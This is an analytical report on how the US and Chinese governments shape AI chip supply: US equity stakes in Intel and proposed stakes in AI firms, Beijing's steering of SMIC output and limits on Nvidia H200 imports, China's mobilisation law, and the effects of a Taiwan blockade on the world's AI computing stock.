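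Congress may supply the missing authority. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) objects that the 15 per cent limit on stakes in the House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would legalise every stake below it. The bill would block another deal like the Korea Zinc venture but permit a stake the size of Intel's. It wouldn't apply to the Intel deal itself, because that money came from the CHIPS Act. Defense One's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would let the Pentagon office that lends to weapons developers take stakes, under an oversight board.

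### Taxpayers' gains and the state's conflicts of interest

Lutnick defended the Intel deal by saying, "We should get an equity stake for our money." Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, agreed. If taxpayers carry part of the risk of a new fab, they have a fair claim to part of the profit, and so far the stake has paid well.

But a rise in the share price is a poor test of a policy meant to secure the supply of chips. The shares would have gained just as much if Intel had built no new fabs and sold its existing CPUs at shortage prices. Before the deal, the government also had a claim to the profits of Intel's new fabs. It gave that up for shares in the whole company, including the personal computer business that caused the fall in October. Sanjay Patnaik of the Brookings Institution told The Cable that he doubted the country would get such plants without government support.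 That is a good argument for helping to pay for fabs, but a grant or a loan would do that just as well.

Laura Taylor-Kale, who ran industrial policy at the Pentagon under Biden, makes a better case for ownership. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026) calls the administration's reading of the law opportunistic and welcomes the Intel lawsuit. She still thinks stakes can be justified in industries essential to defence, because private investors have left gaps in them. The United States once exported rare earth magnets, for example, and now buys them from China.

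The most serious objection is that the government's stake in Intel conflicts with its other roles. The Commerce Department, which holds the shares, also awards CHIPS Act grants to Intel's competitors and decides which chips AMD and Nvidia may export. The armed forces buy chips, and the president sets tariffs on imported ones. If a tariff on chips made in Taiwan sent customers to Intel and lifted its shares by 10 per cent, the government would gain $2.7 billion by the usual valuation, while Nvidia, AMD and buyers of their accelerators would pay more. Officials might have chosen the same tariff if the government owned no shares, but outsiders could not be sure of their reasons. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted by The Cable, adds that companies with political backing have less reason to compete on their products.

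Trump's own finances make the suspicion worse. His disclosures for early 2026 list six transactions involving Intel and 15 involving Nvidia, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s Personal Investments and Government by Deal*. The White House says independent managers handle his investments, and the filings don't show that he timed any trade, but he hasn't put the assets in a blind trust.

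### How the government could sell

When the government rescued banks and carmakers in 2008 and 2009, it bought shares in failing firms and meant to sell them after the crisis. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, also on Lawfare, argues that the new stakes are bids for control without an exit strategy. "Control" is too strong a word at Intel, where the government has to vote its shares with the board. But she is right about the exit, because the agreement sets out how the government may sell but gives it no reason or deadline to do so.

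The agreement barred any sale before 27 August 2026, so the government couldn't have sold at the June peak. Since then it has been free to sell, but only through offerings to a broad range of investors, which rules out passing the whole stake to one rival or foreign fund. Intel (2025) registered the shares for resale soon after the deal, so the paperwork is mostly done. The market could also absorb them. Average daily volume, calculated from the trading figures for 30 October, is about 108 million shares, so the roughly 299 million outside escrow equal less than three days of ordinary trading. The government would have to accept a discount, but the main obstacle to a sale is political.

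Neither party seems eager to sell. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump's Corporate Stakes Are a Gift to the Next Democratic President*, urges Republicans to end the experiment in state shareholding while they still can, but several former Biden officials want to build on it. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and two colleagues have proposed a permanent public investment fund, with varying degrees of supervision by Congress. An administration that believes it is in a long AI race will find it even easier to put off selling. The government was also slow to sell its wartime rubber plants, though hardly anyone had intended to keep them.

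### Stakes in AI companies

In June 2026 Trump said that he wanted to discuss government stakes with the heads of 12 or 15 AI companies, and that the stakes "could be given to the American public". A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) quotes an estimate that the stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Sanders has proposed a public stake of 50 per cent in AI companies.

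Trump and OpenAI both presented their ideas as ways to share wealth, and neither idea would give the state control over chips. Five per cent of the votes is too few to decide anything at a company with a few large investors. If the government passed the shares on to citizens, as Trump suggested, it would lose even those votes. OpenAI also rents much of its computing power, so its shareholders have a share in the value of its leases, while the chips belong to the owner of the data centre.

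A 50 per cent stake with ordinary voting rights would let the government block any decision that needs a majority, and choose the directors whenever the other shareholders disagreed among themselves. Through the directors it could decide which training runs get the company's computing power. Such a stake in a laboratory that rents its chips would bring only the use of what the laboratory has under contract, while one in Google or Amazon would bring influence over accelerator designs, data centres and a cloud business with thousands of other customers.

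Even a small stake could affect how the government uses powers it already has. Doug Farrar, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, said the administration's growing stakes in the AI supply chain could give a future president "an important point of leverage" for regulating the industry. A stake could also give officials a reason to favour the company. If they had to allocate scarce accelerators among AI developers, and the Treasury owned 5 per cent of one and nothing of its rivals, sending chips to that company would also raise the value of the government's shares.

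## China: directing who makes and who gets AI chips

The Chinese state owns shares in chipmakers too, but its officials intervene more directly than the US government has at Intel. They reportedly tell cloud companies which chips to buy and chip factories whom to supply, without changing who owns the companies. Beijing publishes its laws and some of its plans but not these instructions, so outsiders know of them mostly from news reports citing unnamed sources, and often can't tell an order from strong advice.

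### State money for chipmakers

China created a national chip investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, in 2014. Its three rounds, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, raised about 687 billion yuan (some $95 billion), much of it from the finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies. The fund mostly buys minority stakes, including one in Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry. According to CSIS's *Chip Race China Gives Huawei Steering Wheel*, the government has provided more than $100 billion in support for chip self-sufficiency.

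Local governments invest as well. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a reprint of a Nikkei Asia investigation, describes a chipmaker founded in 2023 with support from Huawei and the city of Dongguan. Government funding also helped ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) enter the DRAM business, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). CXMT now depends less on government funding because it raised 66.6 billion yuan ($10 billion) on the Shanghai stock exchange in July 2026.

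Money has not been enough for China's chip industry to catch up. The Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* finds that the industry advanced quickly in earlier decades of state support, but its foreign competitors advanced faster. Today the main obstacle is equipment, because SMIC can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines at any price.

### SMIC's output and Huawei's priority

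Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies on SMIC to make the processor dies. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had begun to intervene in how SMIC shared out its production, trying to put Huawei first. Two people told Nikkei Asia that central and local governments help decide how much capacity each chip designer gets. Huawei has the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and several smaller firms.

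No published rule sets these shares, and neither SMIC nor Huawei answered Nikkei's questions. SMIC's only explanation of how it divides its capacity is commercial. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes SMIC's co-chief executive as saying that the company shifted capacity because demand from Chinese customers was growing faster than demand from others. This doesn't explain how SMIC chooses among its Chinese customers.

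Officials probably do steer SMIC's output, since two newspapers with separate sources have reported it. Their influence on who gets the chips is less clear, because SMIC might have favoured a customer as large as Huawei anyway, as TSMC favours Apple. The reports don't describe officials allotting fixed quantities, as the American metals plan of 1943 did.

Smaller designers have had to work around the shortage. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) reports that the start-up MetaX links several smaller chips made on older processes, which uses much more electricity.

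### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output differ by a factor of four. CEPA cites US Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler, who said in mid-2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* gives SemiAnalysis's projection of 805,000, and Epoch AI also estimates about 800,000. Huawei had stockpiled about 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, so Kessler may have counted only what Chinese fabs could produce.

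Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips. It considers memory the main limit on production and breaks the estimate down by the memory's source.

| Ascend model | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, in place of HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Korean HBM stockpiled before the export ban or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
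| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

In 2025, Bloomberg's sources described a smaller plan of up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend series, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Most current Ascend chips contain two dies, so this would make little more than 800,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Other Chinese designers add to China's total but leave it far below Nvidia's. Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

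Reports disagree about whether dies or memory limit production. Nikkei's sources put China's output of advanced wafers at less than 20,000, presumably a month, and call this a key bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and argued that SMIC would no longer limit Huawei's production.

A rough calculation supports SemiAnalysis. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table need 2.14 million dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A wafer has room for roughly 140 of these. If only 30 per cent worked, Huawei would need just over 4,000 wafers a month, about a fifth of Nikkei's lower figure. Yet according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, production of the 950PR, which needs no HBM, is likely to fall short of demand. Either SMIC's yields are much worse than 30 per cent, or phone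 processors and other chips take up most of the production lines.

Memory limits how many chips with HBM China can make. According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, CXMT was about to start making HBM3E, the type in most accelerators sold in 2026, but only 20 to 30 per cent of its output was usable, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that Huawei doesn't name the maker of its HBM and that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. If so, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Giving Huawei more of SMIC's wafers wouldn't increase the supply of HBM.

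### Instructions not to buy foreign chips

Beijing began to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips in the summer of 2025, just after Washington again allowed sales of the H20. The cyberspace regulator informally told Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to pause new H20 orders, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Patria.cz's *Čína zvažuje omezení přístupu k čipům Nvidie navzdory Trumpovu povolení*. The industry ministry wanted large companies to explain why they had chosen the H20 over a Chinese chip, according to Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*. Nobody published a ban, though the regulator did announce that it had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws.

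A stricter instruction followed that autumn. Two sources told Reuters that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips (Deccan Chronicle, *China Bans Foreign AI Chips From State-Funded Data Centres, Sources Say*). Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove their foreign chips or cancel the orders, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The sources didn't say which agency had issued the guidance or whether it applied nationwide. The guidance could have a very wide reach, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money. At least one private developer in the north-west had to suspend its project.

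A government that pays for a data centre can reasonably attach conditions to the money, as the US did with its chip grants. Telling ByteDance what to buy with its own money is a much bigger step, and Beijing went furthest in doing this with Nvidia's H200 chip.

### The H200: licensed by Washington, held up by Beijing

After the US government cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for export in December 2025, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted. The officials considered tying imports to purchases of Chinese accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports one proposal to bundle every H200 with a fixed ratio of domestic chips.

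Beijing then changed course several times. In mid-January 2026 officials told companies not to buy H200s unless necessary, and told customs agents that the chips could not enter the country, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips*. About two weeks later Beijing approved a first batch, mainly for three internet companies (The Straits Times' *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia's H200*). The batch was more than 400,000 chips, according to Geo News' *Nvidia's first H200 chip shipment granted approval to enter China* (2026). By May the buyers had pulled back after new guidance from Beijing (Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026)). Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports one worry, that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities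 because they had to pass through the United States for Washington to collect its 25 per cent.

In July officials reportedly offered a compromise under which companies could import a limited number of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference, the running of finished models. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports the offer and the stock of chips that had built up by November.

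| | Number of chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' orders by December 2025 | More than 2 million | Unnamed sources |
| Beijing's first approvals, January 2026 | More than 400,000 | Unnamed sources |
| American licences by 11 May 2026 (Nvidia and AMD) | Nearly 880,000 | Official records |
| Imports under the July compromise | Fewer than 200,000 | Unnamed sources |
| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | About 90,000 at most | Company figure of $2.4 billion, at $27,000 a chip |
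| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | Unnamed sources |
| H200s that reached large internet companies | About 10,000 each for "several" firms | One unnamed source |

Nvidia's $2.4 billion sales figure comes from Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, which warns that the figure covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, far more than Nvidia reported selling. Perhaps Nvidia still owns most of them, or the sources' number is too high. Either way, the number that legally reached mainland users was probably in the tens of thousands. If Washington collected its 25 per cent on the whole $2.4 billion, it earned about $600 million from the H200 in the end.

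Nvidia gave no reason when it stopped these shipments in November. By then China had largely refused to accept them, said Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Holding the chips back costs China almost $900 million of computing time a month, at the illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour used earlier. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100 and has more memory, so the stock in Hong Kong has roughly two thirds of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

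### What the state could requisition in an emergency

None of these instructions relied on China's emergency laws, which give the state much stronger powers. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 applies once the standing committee of the national legislature decides on a mobilisation and the president orders it, according to the Library of Congress (2010). All citizens and organisations, including private companies, then "must accept the requisition of civilian resources", as quoted in SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test*. Thorne (2024) told a commission of the US Congress, in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, that the mobilisation system also coordinates peacetime economic development with wartime needs.

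The legislature revised the law on 28 August 2026, effective 1 October. The new version lets the government place resources under its control as well as requisition them, and it penalises people who refuse or deliberately delay, according to Onlinekhabar's *China's new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war*. Governments down to county level may requisition civilian goods when reserves can't meet the need in time (CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law*).

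The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) describes the wider grounds for mobilisation as the key change. The 2010 law already covered threats to China's unification and security, so the new ground is threats to its development. The government could plausibly call a total chip embargo such a threat, even without a war.

The sectors that must provide services after a mobilisation include telecommunications and network security, according to Datenna (2026), a company that analyses Chinese industry. AI data centres aren't listed separately, but state telecom companies run many of them, and the requisition chapter covers civilian facilities and equipment in general. A court would be unlikely to protect a cloud company that argued its data centres weren't covered. Under the National Defence Law of 2020, local governments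 must pay fairly for "direct economic losses" from a requisition (China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020)). That wording probably excludes a cloud company's lost profits, which American law usually excludes too.

The revision alarmed commentators in Taiwan and the West, and Chinese state media rejected the criticism. Domino Theory's *New law prepares Chinese society for wartime crisis* notes that Beijing often uses national laws to codify what local officials already do. The state hasn't needed these powers for AI hardware so far, because companies have followed informal instructions.

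### Pooling computing power across regions

Since 2022, China has tried to build a national computing network under a published policy called "East Data, West Computing". The policy designates eight regional hubs and encourages companies in the crowded east to use data centres in the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. In December 2023 the planning agency published guidance that the hubs should account for more than 60 per cent of new computing power by the end of 2025.

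A much larger plan was still a draft in June 2026. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* cites a Bloomberg report that the planning agency wants to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years and link scattered data centres into one network by 2028. State-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, and at least 80 per cent of the technology would be Chinese. Unlike the instructions to private companies, the plan would give the state direct control of a large amount of installed computing power.

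Weak evidence suggests that the existing centres are underused. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing two Chinese publications, that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing capacity was idle. Reuters reported that July that many centres ran at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and that the government planned a cloud service to sell the surplus. Neither figure distinguishes well between modern accelerators and old or unsuitable machines. Both predate the shortage of 2026, which has probably raised demand, and no reliable national figure seems to have appeared since. Local governments had often built centres to attract investment, without knowing who would use them.

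Pooling helps with part of this problem. A scheduler can send a batch of documents for translation to an idle centre 2,000 kilometres away, because a short delay does no harm. But it can't easily combine ten small centres for one training run, in which thousands of chips exchange data constantly. A job written for Nvidia chips also needs changes before it runs on an Ascend. China can therefore have idle data centres and a severe shortage of training chips at the same time.

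### Faster self-sufficiency or slower AI?

Chinese suppliers have done well. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. SMIC's quarterly revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, with 90.8 per cent coming from China, and its profit more than doubled. CXMT's revenue rose more than sevenfold in the same quarter, though this was due more to worldwide memory prices than to Beijing's actions. Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market was 66 per cent in 2024, according to Bernstein Research figures cited by KrASIA, and Nvidia now puts it at zero. American export controls started that decline, so Beijing's instructions do not fully explain it.

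AI developers have paid for Beijing's import limits. Huawei, Cambricon and others raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent in 2026. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. Large companies have also rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, but this is becoming harder. Nvidia now wants foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. Lau and colleagues report that a US rule of 16 November also restricts such rentals. Each new US restriction on rentals makes Beijing's import limits more costly for Chinese AI developers.

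People who think the policy speeds up self-sufficiency point to software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because the best AI companies have spent years finding their faults. Epoch AI argues that Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei if they had to use its chips, and that Huawei would learn earlier what new models need. There are signs of this. Huawei's engineers helped DeepSeek tune its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend chips, and Alibaba and Tencent offered the model within hours. The South Korean news site OhmyNews reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

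The opposing view is that Beijing is denying its best developers the chips they need. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. It also delayed a release in 2025 because it lacked chips, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Saif Khan, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, said China would fall short of its needs even if it made five times as many chips as estimated. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

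For 2026 the second view is more convincing. An import ban helps a domestic producer when it has chips it can't sell, but Huawei could already sell every Ascend it made. Keeping 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong therefore added little to Huawei's sales and left Chinese developers with less computing power. It also didn't improve CXMT's yields. The benefits have to come later, from better software and from investors who trust that demand for Chinese chips will last. The July compromise would have kept most of those benefits, since developers would still have had to run their finished models on Chinese chips while training new ones on foreign chips that handle training better.

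## A blockade of Taiwan and the struggle over remaining chips

China could stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips by closing the sea and air routes to Taiwan. Other governments would then have to manage with the chips already in their countries' data centres until some months after the blockade ended.

### Production in Taiwan and abroad

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip fabrication run from about 60 to more than 90 per cent, mostly because they measure different things. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that Taiwan had 62 per cent of world capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2024. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, gives 92 per cent, an older figure from when the United States had no such capacity. TSMC's share of about 90 per cent covers the whole company, including its plant in Arizona.

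TSMC makes nearly all its 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, and none of its foreign plants yet runs the 3-nanometre process that AI chips are moving to. Together, the two processes brought in 41 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*.

| TSMC plant | Process | Production |
|---|---|---|
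| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Kumamoto (Japan), first fab | Older processes | Since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Dresden (Germany) | Older processes | 2027 |

The dates come from UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій* and from TSMC's October earnings call, as 张 reports it. The German plant and the first Japanese plant could help carmakers during a blockade, but neither can make the processors for leading accelerators.

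TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes dies for AI chips. But TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so the dies have to be shipped to Taiwan to become working processors, as TechSpot describes. Mint reports plans for at least two packaging plants in Arizona, but in October TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was still assessing packaging capacity in the United States. In a blockade, the Arizona dies would pile up unless another company could package them. Intel is the obvious candidate, but engineers would have to adapt and test designs made for TSMC's packaging technique, which would probably take months.

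The fab also supplies Apple, which expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, and AMD, which makes server processors there. The US government could put accelerators ahead of both, since the plant is under American law, but this would achieve little without packaging. High-bandwidth memory could still arrive from South Korea during a blockade, though perhaps not during a war. China could also disrupt production in Arizona by restricting rare-earth exports. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) cites a Reuters report that TSMC is looking for equipment with fewer rare-earth parts in case China does this.

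### What Washington and Taipei have agreed

On 15 January 2026 the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal meant to move some of this capacity to the United States. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade Investment* (2026), a law firm's summary. Taiwan is to guarantee another $250 billion of credit for them, and the United States is to cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*.

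The deal also rewards companies for building American fabs by exempting some of their imports from US national-security tariffs. According to RTTNews' *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Semiconductor Trade Deal*, a company may import up to 2.5 times a fab's planned capacity without paying these tariffs during construction, and up to 1.5 times the new capacity once the fab is finished. The fab's own output makes up the difference, so the company can still supply 2.5 times the fab's capacity without these tariffs, with 40 per cent of it made in America.

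Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also gave 40 per cent as the deal's aim, but he has described that aim in several ways. Kapoor (2026), in *US, Taiwan reach trade deal with lower tariffs*, reports that he wanted to bring 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. According to NTD's *US, Taiwan Reach $500 Billion Chips Deal*, he also said, "We're going to bring it all over so we become self-sufficient." At a later ceremony in Arizona, he spoke of meeting 40 and then 50 per cent of American demand, which is a different target from a share of Taiwan's industry.

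Taipei describes the deal mainly as a tariff agreement. Its cabinet stressed that the new rate would not be added to existing duties, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, Taiwan Clinch Deal to Cut Tariffs, Boost Chip Investment* (2026), and the rate matches those of Japan and South Korea. In July the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said American capacity would not rival Taiwan's. *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026), from the news agency ANI, quotes him as saying that TSMC plans 16 fabs in Taiwan and that, however many the United States builds, "it won't be that many".

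TSMC's building plans support Kung's argument. The company is working on nearly 20 plants, with 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. Taipei also has a reason to keep most of the industry at home, because many Taiwanese think other countries are more likely to defend the island if they need its chips. Washington wants to be able to withstand the loss of Taiwan's fabs, so the two governments have agreed on investments but not on how much of the industry should move.

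### What a blockade would cost

Bloomberg Economics considers a total blockade unlikely, because it could start a war without giving China control of the island. A milder version might begin with the Chinese coast guard inspecting ships and Beijing ordering aircraft to declare their cargo or land in China first. Beijing could then delay Nvidia's chips while letting others through, in effect allocating TSMC's output without owning its fabs.

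Bloomberg Economics has estimated the first-year cost of a full blockade and of a war between China and the United States.

| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% ($10.6 trillion) |
| United States | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| China | −8.9% | −11% |
| Taiwan | −12.5% | −40% (assumed) |
| *Assumptions* | | |
| Fall in output of advanced electronics | 60% | 75% outside China |
| Fall in output of other chip-using industries | 30% | 65% outside China |
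| Trade between the US and China | 50% tariffs | None |

Both cases assume a full year, to make them comparable with other scenarios. Bloomberg Economics expects a real blockade to end much sooner. A three-month blockade would cost more than a quarter of the yearly figure if the fabs had stood idle, because they could need months to resume exports. Factories elsewhere would run down their chip stocks within weeks.

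The most important assumption is that output falls in proportion to the supply of chips, which may understate the loss. A car needs all its chips, and the Nexperia dispute stopped assembly lines for lack of very cheap parts. In the war case, Bloomberg Economics puts the loss at more than 15 per cent of world GDP if all production that depends on chips stops. Stockpiles would reduce the loss. The financial effects are harder to judge because share prices now depend so heavily on AI, and Bloomberg Economics warns that a crash could be worse than its model implies.

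Other estimates are less useful for AI hardware. Rhodium Group estimated that companies could lose up to $1.6 trillion in revenue a year, which isn't comparable with a loss of GDP. A working paper from the US International Trade Commission, cited by ITIF, estimated that a major disruption would raise American prices for logic chips by 59 per cent. That looks low for a complete cut-off, given that some memory prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025 even though every plant was running.

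China would suffer more than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to chip supply shocks at 2.7 times America's, and the losses in Bloomberg's blockade case have nearly the same ratio. Both studies use input-output tables, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. This imbalance gives Beijing a reason for restraint, but it would help Washington little once a blockade had begun. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise by RAND, an American research institute, in which officials and chip-using companies played through a Chinese attempt at unification and found no good short-term options.

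### Why a captured fab might make no chips

If China invaded and took TSMC's fabs intact, it would still need supplies and services from its opponents to run them. *The Global Microchip Conflict*, from the Indian think tank ORF, lists the main dependencies: design software from the United States, lithography machines from Europe and about 90 per cent of silicon wafers from Japan. The machines also need spare parts and regular service from their makers. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, comes mostly from Japan and spoils in storage. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories "not operable" because they need constant contact with suppliers abroad.

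The engineers are at least as hard to replace. Some would flee and others might refuse to work, and Bloomberg Economics doubts that they would keep the fabs running even during a siege. TSMC seems to think nobody else can run its processes. It is discussing joint use of Terafab, a chip factory Elon Musk plans to build, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant.

Captured fabs would not necessarily stay shut. China has its own equipment makers and experienced engineers, who could probably keep some older lines running and learn a lot from the newer machines. But the leading lines, which make AI chips, would be the first to fail. Washington could also extend its export controls to the island, which Bloomberg Economics thinks possible even after a peaceful unification.

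### The debate over destroying the plants

The best-known proposal goes further and would have Taiwan itself destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. McKinney and Harris (2021) argued in *Broken Nest*, published in a US Army journal, that the United States could no longer be sure of stopping an invasion and should instead make the island not worth taking. Taiwan would announce the threat in advance, and its allies would plan to evacuate the engineers and cut off chip exports to China. Taiwan could also threaten to fire missiles at Chinese fabs, including SMIC's in Shanghai. Sweden had made a similar threat about its iron ore mines to deter Germany in the Second World War.

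Such a threat deters Beijing only if Beijing believes it, and once China invaded, Taiwan would have strong reasons not to carry it out. McKinney and Harris therefore suggested an automatic mechanism that would carry out the threat once an invasion was confirmed. They accepted that Taiwanese people would have grave concerns, but thought the damage would be small compared with that of a war between great powers.

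The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* replied that destroying the fabs would weaken Taiwan's defence, because its missiles need advanced chips, and that an embargo on chips for China would work better. In 2022 the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, Chen Ming-tong, said there was no need to blow up TSMC, because it couldn't make chips without foreign suppliers such as ASML. In 2023 Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up Taiwanese facilities.

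Bloomberg News reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan and had told the Dutch government so. If the report is right, this would be a less drastic threat than explosives, and Beijing would find it more credible, because Taiwan could restart the machines after a failed invasion and so would lose less by disabling them. But a remote command needs a connection, and China would probably cut Taiwan's undersea cables early on. A machine that shut itself down whenever it lost contact would solve this problem, but it would also stop whenever an earthquake broke a cable.

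Neither method fits a blockade. Taiwan would still control the fabs, and everyone outside China would want them to restart as soon as ships could sail again. Destroying them would turn an interruption of months into one of years.

### How much computing power would be left

The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power in January 2026, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. (One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 at 8-bit arithmetic.) Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth at 2.6 times a year. At that rate, the world would have about 39 million H100-equivalents at the start of a blockade on 1 January 2027.

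It is much less certain how many of these would fail. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the life of AI hardware at several years, but gives no yearly failure rate and doesn't subtract retired chips. The best public evidence may be Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted training 220 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would be lost in a year at that rate. Many faults go away after a restart or a repair, so 9 per cent is probably too high in normal times. In a blockade, though, operators would run short of spare parts and have to strip broken servers to repair others.

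With a starting stock *C*₀ and a share *f* of chips failing for good each year, the stock after *t* years without new supply is:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × (1 − *f*)^*t*

| Permanent failures per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37.8 million | 36.7 million |
| 9% | 35.5 million | 32.3 million |
| 20% | 31.2 million | 25.0 million |
| *No blockade, for comparison* | *about 100 million* | *about 250 million* |

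The last row ignores failures and assumes that new capacity keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024. That rate may be too optimistic in a chip shortage. Even so, the main loss is clearly the growth that would not happen. If 9 per cent of chips failed each year, the world would still have 83 per cent of its computing power after two years, but only 13 per cent of what it would otherwise have had. AI companies that have borrowed against that growth would be in financial trouble long before their chips wore out.

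The table leaves out chips that had left Taiwan but not yet reached a customer. At the late-2026 production rate, eight weeks' output is about 5 million H100-equivalents, so even part of it could make up for many of the first year's failures.

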